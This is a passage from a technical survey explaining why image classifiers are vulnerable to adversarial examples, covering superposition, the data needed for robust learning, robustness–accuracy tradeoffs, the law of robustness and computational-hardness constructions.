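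*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier method that involves no noise. It started from a real training image outside the target class and changed it only within a random flat slice of the 3,072-dimensional input space. In three dimensions, a random plane and a random line almost always meet, because their dimensions add up to three, while two random lines almost always miss. By the same principle, if slices need d* dimensions before a search reliably finds images that the network assigns to the target class with 50% confidence, the region of that class has an effective dimension of about 3,072 − d*. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the effective dimension was above 3,000 for every class.

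This supports the claim that the regions are very large, but Fort and colleagues also found that the regions had higher dimensions in networks that were more accurate, wider or trained on more images, and in networks that were more robust to random noise and 15 common kinds of image corruption. Networks trained on random labels had lower dimensions. Averaging the outputs of several networks was the only change that improved accuracy while lowering the dimension. They did not test adversarial robustness, so the two sets of results do not directly contradict each other. Still, a large region cannot be a defect in every respect if it accompanies better accuracy and greater resistance to noise.

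The confidence threshold creates a separate difficulty, because a threshold of 0.9 includes most of a standard network's ordinary images but excludes most of a robust network's. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident about test images that they label correctly, while robust CIFAR-10 networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident. Halving all the scores of a two-class network shows the effect of this difference. The labels and the robust accuracy stay the same, but an input with 95% confidence now has 81%, and the perceptual manifold shrinks to the inputs that previously had at least 98.8%. The network would then appear to have smaller regions that lie farther from other images, although its boundary has not moved.

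Salvatore and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 for ImageNet, but they report no comparison of different thresholds on the same networks. Such a comparison could, for example, set each network's threshold at its own median confidence on correctly labelled images, which would show how much of the trend remains. They also mention in their appendix that the search failed for one class in each of two robust networks, and that they avoided networks whose gradients make such a search difficult.

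Even if the trend held up under these checks, it would not show that smaller regions cause robustness. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to have smaller regions. Adversarial training may produce both the robustness and the smaller regions, in which case shrinking the regions in some other way might not help. A direct test would be to lower the regions' dimension without adversarial training and then attack the network.

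### More features than dimensions

Experiments on small artificial networks come closer to such a test, though they change how a network stores its features and not the size of its class regions. A network represents a feature as a direction in the space of its units' activations. If it has more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and researchers then say that the features are in superposition. When features with strengths aᵢ and directions vᵢ are active together, the network's reading of feature j is

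aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. This interference is usually small, because a natural image activates only a few features at a time. An attacker can activate many at once. If a feature overlaps by 0.2 with each of 50 others and the attacker activates each of those by 0.1, the reading rises by 1, as much as if the feature itself were fully present. Superposition could thus explain how images with unnatural combinations of features end up in a class's region.

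In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They increased superposition by making each feature active less often in the data. Vulnerability to adversarial examples rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in the example they examined closely, the adversarially trained network had half the average interference of the ordinary one.

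In real image classifiers, Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction, since no one knows how to set the amount of superposition in them. They fitted a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the first one's activations from a small number of learned features, to each of several versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet network, with different degrees of adversarial training. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis read as a sign of less superposition. In the last group of layers, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, as their account predicts, but a single-step attack raised it only to 128. They accept that other causes may contribute.

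*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) tested networks with and without superposition on an artificial task where the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. Networks with as many dimensions as classes had no superposition, and 1,000 attempted attacks at each strength produced no adversarial example. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the changes to the inputs closely matched those calculated from the overlaps between features. Attacks transferred between networks 98% of the time when the data forced all networks into the same arrangement of features, and 5% of the time when the arrangements varied freely.

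Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer before the output of CIFAR-10 classifiers and used the overlaps to predict how an attack on one class would affect the scores of the others. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples. In networks without a narrow layer, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 under strong weight decay, which regularises a network by penalising large weights, because this compressed the network's representation. So although regularisation keeps a linear boundary from tilting, it may increase interference in a deep network.

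In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi connected superposition with non-robust features. He repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 units, but made 30 features strong and 70 weak, with the weak ones standing for non-robust features. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity he tried. Ordinary networks dropped none at the two highest levels. On this account, adversarial training reduces superposition because the network has fewer features left to store.

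The design makes this outcome likely. A weak feature had a value of at most 0.2, while the attack, set at a tenth of the average input length, had a length of roughly 1. The attack could therefore erase or reverse any weak feature, so a network trained against it gains little by storing one. Ordinary training has no attacker, so even a weak signal is useful. If image classifiers also discard weak features when trained against attacks, they lose patterns that help with unaltered images, which would fit the lower clean accuracy that Paiton and colleagues measured in the adversarially trained network.

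## The case that learning an accurate boundary takes too much data

Every practical classifier learns its boundary from a limited number of examples. The learned boundary can classify nearly all test inputs correctly and still be slightly out of place, like the bean-sorting machine's line at 20.4 mm, and an attacker can target the misplaced part. On this account, a robust boundary exists, but finding it takes far more data than reaching high clean accuracy does. Well before adversarial examples became a concern, statisticians had worked out how quickly a boundary improves with data when there is no attacker.

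### How quickly a boundary improves with data

Let η(x) be the probability that an input x belongs to class B rather than class A. For a bean whose length and width add up to s millimetres, η is 1/(1 + exp(−2(s − 20))). The probability that a bean is a B is 98% if its sum is 22 mm, 69% if it is 20.4 mm, and 50% if it is 20 mm. Even the Bayes-optimal rule mislabels a bean with probability η or 1 − η, whichever is smaller. Averaged over all beans, this probability is about 8%, which is the irreducible error that more data cannot lower.

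More data can lower only the excess error, which is the error rate above that of the Bayes-optimal rule. Giving x the less probable label adds |2η(x) − 1| to the chance of a mistake. That is 38 percentage points at 20.4 mm and almost nothing very close to 20 mm. Such mistakes are also the hardest to avoid where η is near one half, because a small misestimate of η is enough to reverse the label. The difficulty of a task therefore depends on how much of the data lies there. The margin condition limits this amount:

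P(0 < |η(x) − ½| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α for every t > 0.

A larger α means fewer ambiguous inputs.

Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, found the best possible rate at which the excess error can fall under this condition. They assumed that the data fill a region of d-dimensional space with a density that is nowhere close to zero, and that η has smoothness β. (If β = 1, η changes at a limited rate, and higher values require smooth slopes as well.) With n examples, the excess error of the best method on the hardest such task is of order

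n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

This is a minimax rate, meaning that no method can guarantee a faster one for all tasks of this kind. The rate depends on the dimension because a method has to estimate η at x from examples near x. Cutting each axis into ten intervals gives 100 cells to fill with examples in two dimensions and ten billion in ten dimensions. The table shows what this rate means for α = 1 and β = 1.

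| Dimensions | Rate | Growth in data needed to halve the excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| 10 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| 100 | n^(−1/51) | 2 × 10¹⁵ times |
| 3,072 | n^(−1/1537) | 5 × 10⁴⁶² times |

Image classifiers learn much faster than the last row implies, so natural images must be far from the hardest case. The same formula shows one way this can happen. If β grows in step with d, the rate for α = 1 is n^(−2/3) in any dimension, although the constant factor may still be huge. A gap with no data between the classes helps even more. Audibert and Tsybakov proved that if η is never within some fixed distance of one half, the excess error can fall exponentially with n. Theorists have long had fast rates for older methods, but *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) notes that nobody had shown rates better than 1/n for deep networks,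 even under the strongest assumptions.

The shape of the boundary also matters. *High-dimensional classification problems with Barron regular boundaries under margin conditions* (2024) points out that classical smoothness assumptions about the boundary still lead to a curse of dimension. In *Minimax learning rates for estimating binary classifiers under margin conditions*, García and Petersen (2025) removed label noise to isolate the effect of shape. They assumed that at most a share Cε^γ of the data lies within a distance ε of the boundary. If the boundary is a surface with limited slope, the best rate at which the error falls with n samples is n^(−γ/(γ+d−1)), up to logarithmic factors. With γ = 1 and d = 3,072 dimensions, halving the error takes about 10⁹²⁵ times as much data. For Barron boundaries, which can be built from waves whose total strength, weighted by frequency, is limited, the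 rate is close to n^(−γ/(γ+2)) in high dimensions. With γ = 1, halving the error then takes only about eight times as much data.

A large γ also offsets the effect of high dimension. When γ equals d − 1, even a boundary constrained only by a limited slope can be learned at the rate n^(−1/2). But García and Petersen observe that if no data fall between the classes, many boundaries are equally valid. This helps clean accuracy but hurts robustness. If the rule that sorts dark from light images used an average brightness of 0.31 as its threshold instead of 0.5, it would still mislabel fewer than one dark image in a million, but raising every value by about three grey levels would push a typical dark image across the threshold.

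### What an attacker adds to the rate

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) extends the theory to an attacker who can move each input by an ℓ2 distance of up to r. It defines the excess error under attack as the error under attack minus the Bayes-optimal error without an attack. This excess has two sources: the excess error without an attack, and the share of inputs that have a differently labelled point within r, whether or not the classifier labels those inputs correctly. The paper proves that the excess under attack is between half the sum of these two quantities and the full sum.

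With equal smoothness in all directions and αβ < 1, the optimal rate is

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

The first term is the rate of Audibert and Tsybakov. The second does not depend on n, so more data cannot reduce it, and in the hardest cases it remains even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. When αβ > 1, the second term is proportional to r.

The attack term comes from thin strips and small islands in the class regions. Suppose the region of class A contains a strip of width h where B is slightly more probable. A classifier that ignores the strip adds about h^(β+1) to its ordinary error. A classifier that labels the strip B creates new stretches of boundary, and every input within r of them becomes vulnerable, which adds about r to its error under attack. If β = 1 and r = 0.01, on inputs scaled from 0 to 1, the two increases are equal at h = 0.1. So a robust classifier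 should ignore strips up to about ten times as wide as the attack radius r, and it must smooth its estimate of η more heavily than an ordinary classifier does.

If η is smoother in some directions than in others, the statistical term depends on the harmonic mean of the smoothness across all directions. The attack term depends only on the least smooth direction, where η can cross one half most often within a short distance. Making the other directions smoother therefore reduces the amount of data needed, but not the order of the damage an attacker can do.

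Zhang and colleagues also built a classifier that reaches the optimal rate without knowing the smoothness in advance. They hold back part of the data and choose the amount of smoothing that works best on that part under attack. On breast-cancer records with three measurements per case, the classifier's average test error over a range of attack sizes was 6.35%, compared with 6.79% for an adversarially trained neural network.

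The statistical term grows greatly between three measurements and 3,072. With 10,000 examples, r = 0.01, β = 1 and α = ½, and ignoring constants, both terms are about 0.03 in two dimensions. In ten dimensions the statistical term is 0.32 and the attack term is still 0.03, and in 3,072 dimensions the statistical term is above 0.99. In this theory the attacker hardly matters in high dimensions, because learning has already failed without one. With images, by contrast, clean accuracy is high and robust accuracy is low. The theory also assumes that the density of the data lies between two positive constants throughout the cube, which rules out both empty space between the classes and the localised distributions of Pal and colleagues. A statistical explanation of adversarial images needs a task that is easy to learn without an attacker and hard to learn with one.

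### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs such a task. The two classes are equally common, and their inputs follow bell curves centered on two opposite points, θ and −θ, in d dimensions. The length of θ is √d, so a typical feature has a mean of about 1 or −1, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4). The learner has to estimate θ from examples.

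Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and noise with a standard deviation of 6. A learner can use a single labelled example as the weights of a linear classifier, reversing its signs if it comes from the second class. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over 10,000 features. The score for a new input averages 10,000 in the direction of the correct class, with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so the classifier is wrong about 0.3% of the time.

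An attacker who can change each feature by 0.25 can avoid this cancellation by choosing every change to lower the score. The attack lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and noise raises the average absolute value from 1 to about 4.9. The score therefore falls by about 12,100, and accuracy drops to 28%. With the true means as weights, the same attack would lower the score by only 2,500, the noise in the score would be 600, and the classifier would make practically no errors. The learner can get closer to the true means by averaging several examples, and five are enough for a robust accuracy of 99%. With a million features, and noise raised to 19 so that one example still gives a clean error of about 0.3%, the learner needs 23 examples to reach the same robust accuracy.

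Schmidt and colleagues proved that this growth is unavoidable. If the ℓ∞ perturbation limit ε is at most ¼, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough to reach a robust error of 1%. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, every learning method has an expected robust error of almost one half, no better than always giving the same answer.

The proof depends on how much the examples reveal about θ. Given the examples, the learner's best prediction for new inputs is one bell-shaped cloud for each class, centred at some point z and at −z. When the examples are few and noisy, every coordinate of z is smaller than ε, so an attacker can subtract z from the inputs of one class and add it to those of the other. Both clouds then have the same centre, and nothing in the examples helps to separate them. The same two changes work against every classifier, because the argument doesn't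 depend on which one is used. This may be another reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

However, the amount of extra data needed for robustness depends strongly on the type of data. In a second task, each feature is either 1 or −1 and matches its class slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for clean accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to 1 or −1 needs no additional examples, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. MNIST digits are almost black and white, and when Schmidt and colleagues added a similar thresholding step to their networks, the networks needed far fewer digits to become robust. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

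It is also unclear how far the bell-curve task applies to photographs. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general version, in which good clean accuracy requires n₀ examples instead of one. Robust accuracy then requires about ε²√(d/n₀) times as many. For ε = ¼ and ignoring constants, this factor is above 1 only if d is more than 256 times n₀. With 150,528 dimensions, robust accuracy therefore requires no extra data once n₀ exceeds about 590, and ImageNet networks learn from far more examples than that.

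The evidence that robustness takes more data in practice therefore comes mainly from experiments. Schmidt and colleagues trained a large network adversarially on CIFAR-10. It learned to label the training images correctly even under attack, but on test images its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and only 47% under attack. This gap between robustness on training and test images suggests that the network had too few examples. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did.

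### Unlabelled images as a substitute

The shortage is much easier to fix if it is of images rather than labels. Carmon and colleagues reasoned that robustness mostly requires a classifier's answer to stay the same around each natural image, and that one can check this without knowing the correct label. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps.

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
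2. Let it guess labels for a large collection of unlabelled images.
3. Train a second network to be robust on both collections together.

In the bell-curve task this removes the need for extra labels. If the first classifier guesses right two times out of three, the wrong guesses cancel half of the right ones when the learner averages the inputs with their guessed labels, which leaves a third of the signal. The noise keeps shrinking as more inputs are added, so the weights still end up pointing in the right direction. Carmon and colleagues proved that n₀ labelled examples are enough when the number of unlabelled ones is a constant factor larger than the number of examples needed with full labelling. The constants in their two guarantees differ by a factor of 72, so the theorem does not show that unlabelled inputs are nearly as good as labelled ones.

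In practice, unlabelled images improve robustness nearly as much as labelled ones. For SVHN, Carmon and colleagues started with 73,000 labelled images and added 531,000 more with the labels removed. Robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 rose from 75.3% to 86.0%. Restoring the true labels raised it only to 86.4%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10, where unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones.

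For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues also collected 500,000 new images from a much larger set of small pictures, using a classifier to find suitable ones. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the best previous method that used only the 50,000 labelled images. The labels mattered so little that 8,000 of them, together with the new images, were enough to beat networks trained robustly on all 50,000. But a fifth of the new images already gave about half of the gain, which suggests that each further improvement takes more images than the last. (Carmon and colleagues caution that difficulties in tuning the training make this trend hard to judge.)

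The added images also have to be relevant. In the bell-curve model, if only a fraction of them belong to the task and the rest are noise, the number of relevant images needed is inversely proportional to that fraction. When half are relevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant images, and so four times as many in total. Synthetic images, likewise, are useful to the extent that they resemble real ones. Irrelevant images seem to do less harm in real collections than in the model. Carmon and colleagues still found clear gains when half of the images were irrelevant, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) describes settings in which unlabelled images from outside the original domain helped more than those from inside it.

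*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) concludes from a bell-curve model that robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) goes beyond that model, showing that a method for learning barely robust classifiers can be turned into one for learning strongly robust classifiers using only unlabelled data. This requires another classifier that rarely errs on natural inputs to supply the labels. That classifier doesn't have to be robust at all, so an ordinarily trained network will do.

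### A conflict that more data cannot resolve

In all of these tasks, a classifier can be both accurate and robust once it has enough data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task where no classifier can be both, however much data it has. Each input has one strong feature, which is 1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that is very slightly positive in one class and equally negative in the other.

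Say there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other. One alone is almost useless, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its mean is therefore two standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign gives the right class 97.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.04 toward the wrong class moves that mean to two standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. A shift of 0.04 cannot turn the strong feature from 1 into −1.

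| Features the classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy when each feature can shift by 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak features only | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| All features, combined in the best way for clean inputs | 99.2% | 9.8% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

The classifier in the second row is Bayes-optimal. It relies on the weak features, which is optimal when nobody tampers with them but makes it fragile when someone does. A robust classifier has to give up the 4.2 percentage points of accuracy that these features add. Ilyas and colleagues call such features useful but not robust.

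No combination of the features avoids this loss. Consider inputs whose strong feature points to class A and whose weak features point to class B. Without an attacker, these are B inputs with a misleading strong feature, so an accurate classifier must label them B. But an attacker can make an A input look exactly like them, and its correct label is still A. These attacked A inputs are 19 times as common as the natural B inputs, because the strong feature is right 95% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this setting, a classifier with clean error of at most δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy.

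The theorem concerns the distribution itself, so it holds even with unlimited data. Zhang and colleagues found a similar but milder conflict. For certain attack sizes, no classifier can achieve both the best ordinary learning rate and the best rate under attack. In their one-dimensional example, however, both kinds of excess error go to zero as the number of examples n grows. Requiring the best ordinary rate raises the excess error under attack by a factor of order n^(1/24), and n^(1/24) is only about 1.8 for a million examples.

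Image experiments suggest both a shortage of data and a real conflict between robustness and accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training sets were small, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when they were large. That fits the view that adversarial training discards patterns that become useful once there is enough data to learn them. But more data can recover some of the lost accuracy. The robust CIFAR-10 network that Carmon and colleagues trained with extra images had a clean accuracy of 89.7%, compared with 84.9% for the earlier method. Ordinary training on the same images gave 96.4% and no robustness. The remaining difference of nearly seven points may result from ignoring weak features, or it may shrink further with more images.

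### When robustness costs no accuracy

The weak features in this task are fragile because each has its own independent noise. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, studied inputs whose many features all depend on a few hidden variables. The class determines the average of k hidden variables z, which follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The observed input has d features and is x = φ(Wz), where W is a table of d × k weights and φ is an increasing function applied to each feature. Let σ be the smallest singular value of W, which is the least amount by which W stretches a change in the hidden variables. Javanmard and Mehrabi proved that the Bayes-optimal classifier loses almost no accuracy under attack when

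ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p)/σ

goes to zero as d grows. Here p is 2 for the ℓ2 norm, and the factor d^(1/2 − 1/p) approaches √d for the ℓ∞ norm.

To fool the classifier, the attacker has to change the apparent values of the hidden variables. If W stretches all directions equally and each feature has a standard deviation of 1, then σ = √(d/k), and an ℓ2 change of length ε shifts the hidden variables by at most ε√(k/d), so the attack gets weaker as the number of features per hidden variable grows. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can change every feature by up to ε, which offsets this effect, and the largest possible shift is ε√k regardless of the number of features.

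When the 10,000 weak features have independent noise, there are as many hidden variables as features. Changing each feature by 0.04 then shifts the average by 0.04 × √10,000 = 4 standard deviations, enough to move it from two standard deviations on one side of the boundary to two on the other. If the features instead depended on only 35 hidden variables, with the same clean accuracy of 97.7%, the shift would be at most 0.24 standard deviations and the classifier's accuracy would remain at least 96.1%. Javanmard and Mehrabi cite estimates that MNIST digits vary in about 14 independent ways and CIFAR-10 images in about 35.

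Low-dimensional data do not protect every classifier. A classifier that uses only one feature stays vulnerable however many others there are, because it ignores the agreement between them. But a classifier can benefit from the hidden structure without being given it in advance. Javanmard and Mehrabi proved that when φ leaves its input unchanged, an adversarially trained linear classifier also loses almost no accuracy under attack once the same condition holds. In simulations with 100 features and 300 examples, adversarial training also worked for three other choices of φ.

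Having few hidden variables is not enough to meet the condition, because σ depends on the direction that W stretches least. Even if photographs vary in only a few dozen ways, one of these, such as a faint texture, may help to predict the class while barely changing the pixels. In that case σ is small and the theorem gives no protection.

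## The case that robustness takes too many parameters or too much computation

Even with plenty of data, a learner needs a model large enough to represent a robust boundary and an algorithm that can find that boundary in a reasonable time. Theorists have constructed tasks for which a robust classifier exists but either requires an impractically large model or takes too long to find. It is much less clear whether recognising photographs is such a task.

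### The law of robustness

The Lipschitz constant L of a function f measures how fast its output can change. It is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖₂

holds for every pair of inputs. If the sign of f determines the label and f is 1 at some image, no ℓ2 change shorter than 1/L can alter that image's label. For the dark and light images with 784 values, a suitable f is ten times the difference between an image's average brightness and 0.5. It is at least 1 for light images and at most −1 for dark ones. Its Lipschitz constant is 10/28, or 0.36, so the classifier withstands any change shorter than 2.8.

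Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many parameters a model needs to fit noisy data while keeping its Lipschitz constant L small. They considered n examples with d-dimensional inputs and labels between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the variance of the label given the input, averaged over inputs. If labels are 1 or −1 and 1% of them are wrong, σ² is about 0.04. Even a rule that outputs the average label for each input has a mean squared error of about σ², so a model with a lower training error has memorised some of the noise.

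The theorem has three conditions.

1. The model has p adjustable parameters of limited size, and small changes to them have limited effects on its output.
2. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of a limited number of distributions that do. Here isoperimetry means that a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c.
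3. The noise level is above zero.

Then, with high probability, every such model with a mean squared training error of at most σ² − τ has

L ≥ (τ/σ)·√(nd/p),

up to constant and logarithmic factors. Fitting n labels usually takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a constant L takes about nd.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random, each 1 or −1, and the model must fit them exactly. Isoperimetry keeps a function within roughly L/√d of its average on almost all inputs, so at least one of the values 1 and −1 has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²). About half of the examples have that label, so the function fits all of them with a probability of at most about exp(−nd/L²). Ignoring logarithmic factors, p parameters can represent about exp(p) distinguishable functions. The probability that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny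 unless L is at least about √(nd/p). For approximate fits, Bubeck and Sellke show that a model whose error is below the noise level must correlate with the random part of the labels, and they bound the probability of such a correlation in the same way.

### What the law means for real networks

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. For a network with p = 36.5 million parameters, √(nd/p) is about 2, and lowering it to 1 would take about 154 million parameters.

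These figures ignore constants, which matter a great deal. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the theorem with every constant explicit. For Gaussian inputs and the same network, this version guarantees only that the Lipschitz constant is at least about 0.002, even with the other quantities set as favourably as possible. Two random inputs of length 1 are typically 1.41 apart, so any function that is 1 at one of them and −1 at the other already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.41. Peter did not optimise the constants, and the true threshold may be far higher. The theorem shows how the required size grows with n and d, but not that a particular CIFAR-10 network is too small.

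The right value of d is also uncertain, because photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with MNIST experiments by Madry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke guessed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixels. This gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust ImageNet networks of 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call the comparison highly speculative, and it depends almost entirely on the guessed dimension. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's dimension, which with 14 million images would require only 560 million parameters. Some networks of the time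 already had that many.

Training a large robust network and then compressing it into a small one does not get around the law. It gains at most a logarithmic factor, because the theorem applies to the small network regardless of how it was made. Stopping the training before the error falls below the noise level does avoid the law's conclusion, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness.

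The factor d also requires isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a bound for general distributions in which √(n/p) replaces √(nd/p), so a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. For CIFAR-10, n is in the tens of thousands, while nd is more than a hundred million.

The limit on parameter size is necessary for deeper networks. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter that can fit most of an exponentially large set of random labels with a moderate Lipschitz constant. The parameter can be so large that its value can select one function from an enormous list. Two-layer networks with piecewise-linear units cannot do this. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that such a network with m units has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/m),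 up to a logarithmic factor. Each unit bends the function along a flat surface, and bends along different surfaces cannot cancel everywhere. A small Lipschitz constant therefore limits the size of every bend, however large the weights are.

### Why enough parameters do not ensure robustness

A simple construction shows that about nd parameters are enough to satisfy the law. It places a bump of height yᵢ at each training input xᵢ, falling to zero at a distance of 1. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always more than 1 apart, so each bump is zero at the other training inputs, and the function fits every label with a constant L. Storing the inputs and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers. But a new random point is also almost always more than 1 from every training input, so the function outputs zero there and does not generalize.

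Having enough parameters does not guarantee smoothness. Peter cites a study by Bombari and colleagues of models that train only the last layer on top of random features. By their measure of sensitivity, these models stayed fragile however many parameters they had, whereas another simplified kind of network became robust at about nd parameters.

A large Lipschitz constant also does not prove that a classifier is fragile, because the steep part of the function may be far from any image. *The Price of Robustness* therefore uses the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Suppose a classifier comes from a finite collection of about exp(p) rules, where p is at least n, and fits all n examples. According to Peter's summary, the average distance is then at most of order p/(n√d). When p is close to n, this is of order 1/√d, so the classifier must be fragile in high dimensions.

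Robustness on unseen inputs can take far more parameters than robustness on the training set. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) shows that for n training examples with d dimensions each, a number of parameters proportional to nd is enough for the training set. For unseen inputs, some tasks require a number that grows exponentially with d, even when a flat boundary separates the classes. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the number can still be exponential in k. These results concern the hardest tasks of each kind, and an easier task, such as telling dark images from light ones, can need only one unit.

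### Tasks where a robust classifier is hard to find

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) considered four reasons why known methods might fail: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. They argued that data is probably not the main obstacle. Suppose a learner has N candidate classifiers, one of which makes no errors under attack. It can test every candidate on attacked examples and keep the best. Ignoring constants, about ln(N)/κ examples are enough to find one with a robust error of at most κ. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates and a target error of 1%, the learner needs about 69,000 examples, but it would also have to test all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, which is far too much computation.

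They then constructed a task where every learner of a certain kind faces a similarly hopeless search. The task has a hidden set of perpendicular directions in d-dimensional space. Along each of these, one class clusters around certain values and the other clusters around values in between. In every other direction, both classes follow the same bell curve. Even along the hidden directions, each class's mean, variance and many higher moments match those of a bell curve. A classifier that uses the hidden directions can separate the classes even after a perturbation, but the two classes are nearly indistinguishable to a learner that has not found those directions.

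The proof covers statistical-query learners, which have no access to individual examples and receive only the approximate average of a chosen function over each class. Gradient descent fits this description because each gradient is an average over examples. Any such learner needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d, although about d examples contain enough information.

The task described so far is hard to learn even without an attacker. To make ordinary learning easy, Bubeck and colleagues added a coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can use this coordinate alone to label every input correctly. An attacker who can change an input by slightly more than ρ can make the coordinate useless, which leaves only the part that is hard to learn.

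Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, replaced the restriction on the learner with an assumption from cryptography. A pseudo-random generator expands a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. The classifier's task is to tell the generator's outputs from random strings. If the generator turns 500 bits into 1,000, it has at most 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Nearly every random string differs from every output in more than 100 positions, so a classifier that searches through all the outputs can withstand 50 flipped bits, but no efficient classifier does much better than guessing.

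Some generators have a trapdoor, a secret key that makes their outputs easy to recognise. Bubeck and colleagues used one based on a product of two large primes, with the two primes as the key. An efficient classifier therefore exists, and identifying it takes only about as many examples as the key has bits. But an efficient algorithm for learning it would refute a standard cryptographic assumption. As before, an extra bit that reveals the label makes the task easy for a learner that need not be robust.

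In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019), Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan found a weakness in this construction. The key works only on unaltered outputs, so the efficient classifier has to try every way of undoing the attacker's changes. For a 1,000-bit string, three flipped bits give about 166 million possibilities and ten give more than 10²³. They solved this with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a decoder can undo many changes at once. In their version, an efficient robust classifier withstands changes to an eighth of the bits, yet learning one is hard if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them.

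All of these tasks are highly contrived. The only easily learned evidence is a single fragile label, and the rest of the input is designed to look random. A photograph of a dog isn't divided this way, and the animal's visible shape is neither fragile nor encrypted.

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. Any task that has an efficient robust classifier but is hard to learn robustly, in their sense, can be used to build a one-way function. If the task has some further natural properties, it yields a weak form of public-key cryptography. They would be very surprised if photographs could be used to build cryptography, and suggest that an undiscovered algorithm may efficiently learn robust classifiers for natural tasks. However, their definition of hardness is strict, because a single efficient attacker must reduce every efficient learner to guessing. A task on which learners get stuck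 at 70% robust accuracy would not count as hard. They also count any running time polynomial in the input size d as efficient, including d⁵, which is about 3 × 10¹⁷ steps for 3,072 dimensions.

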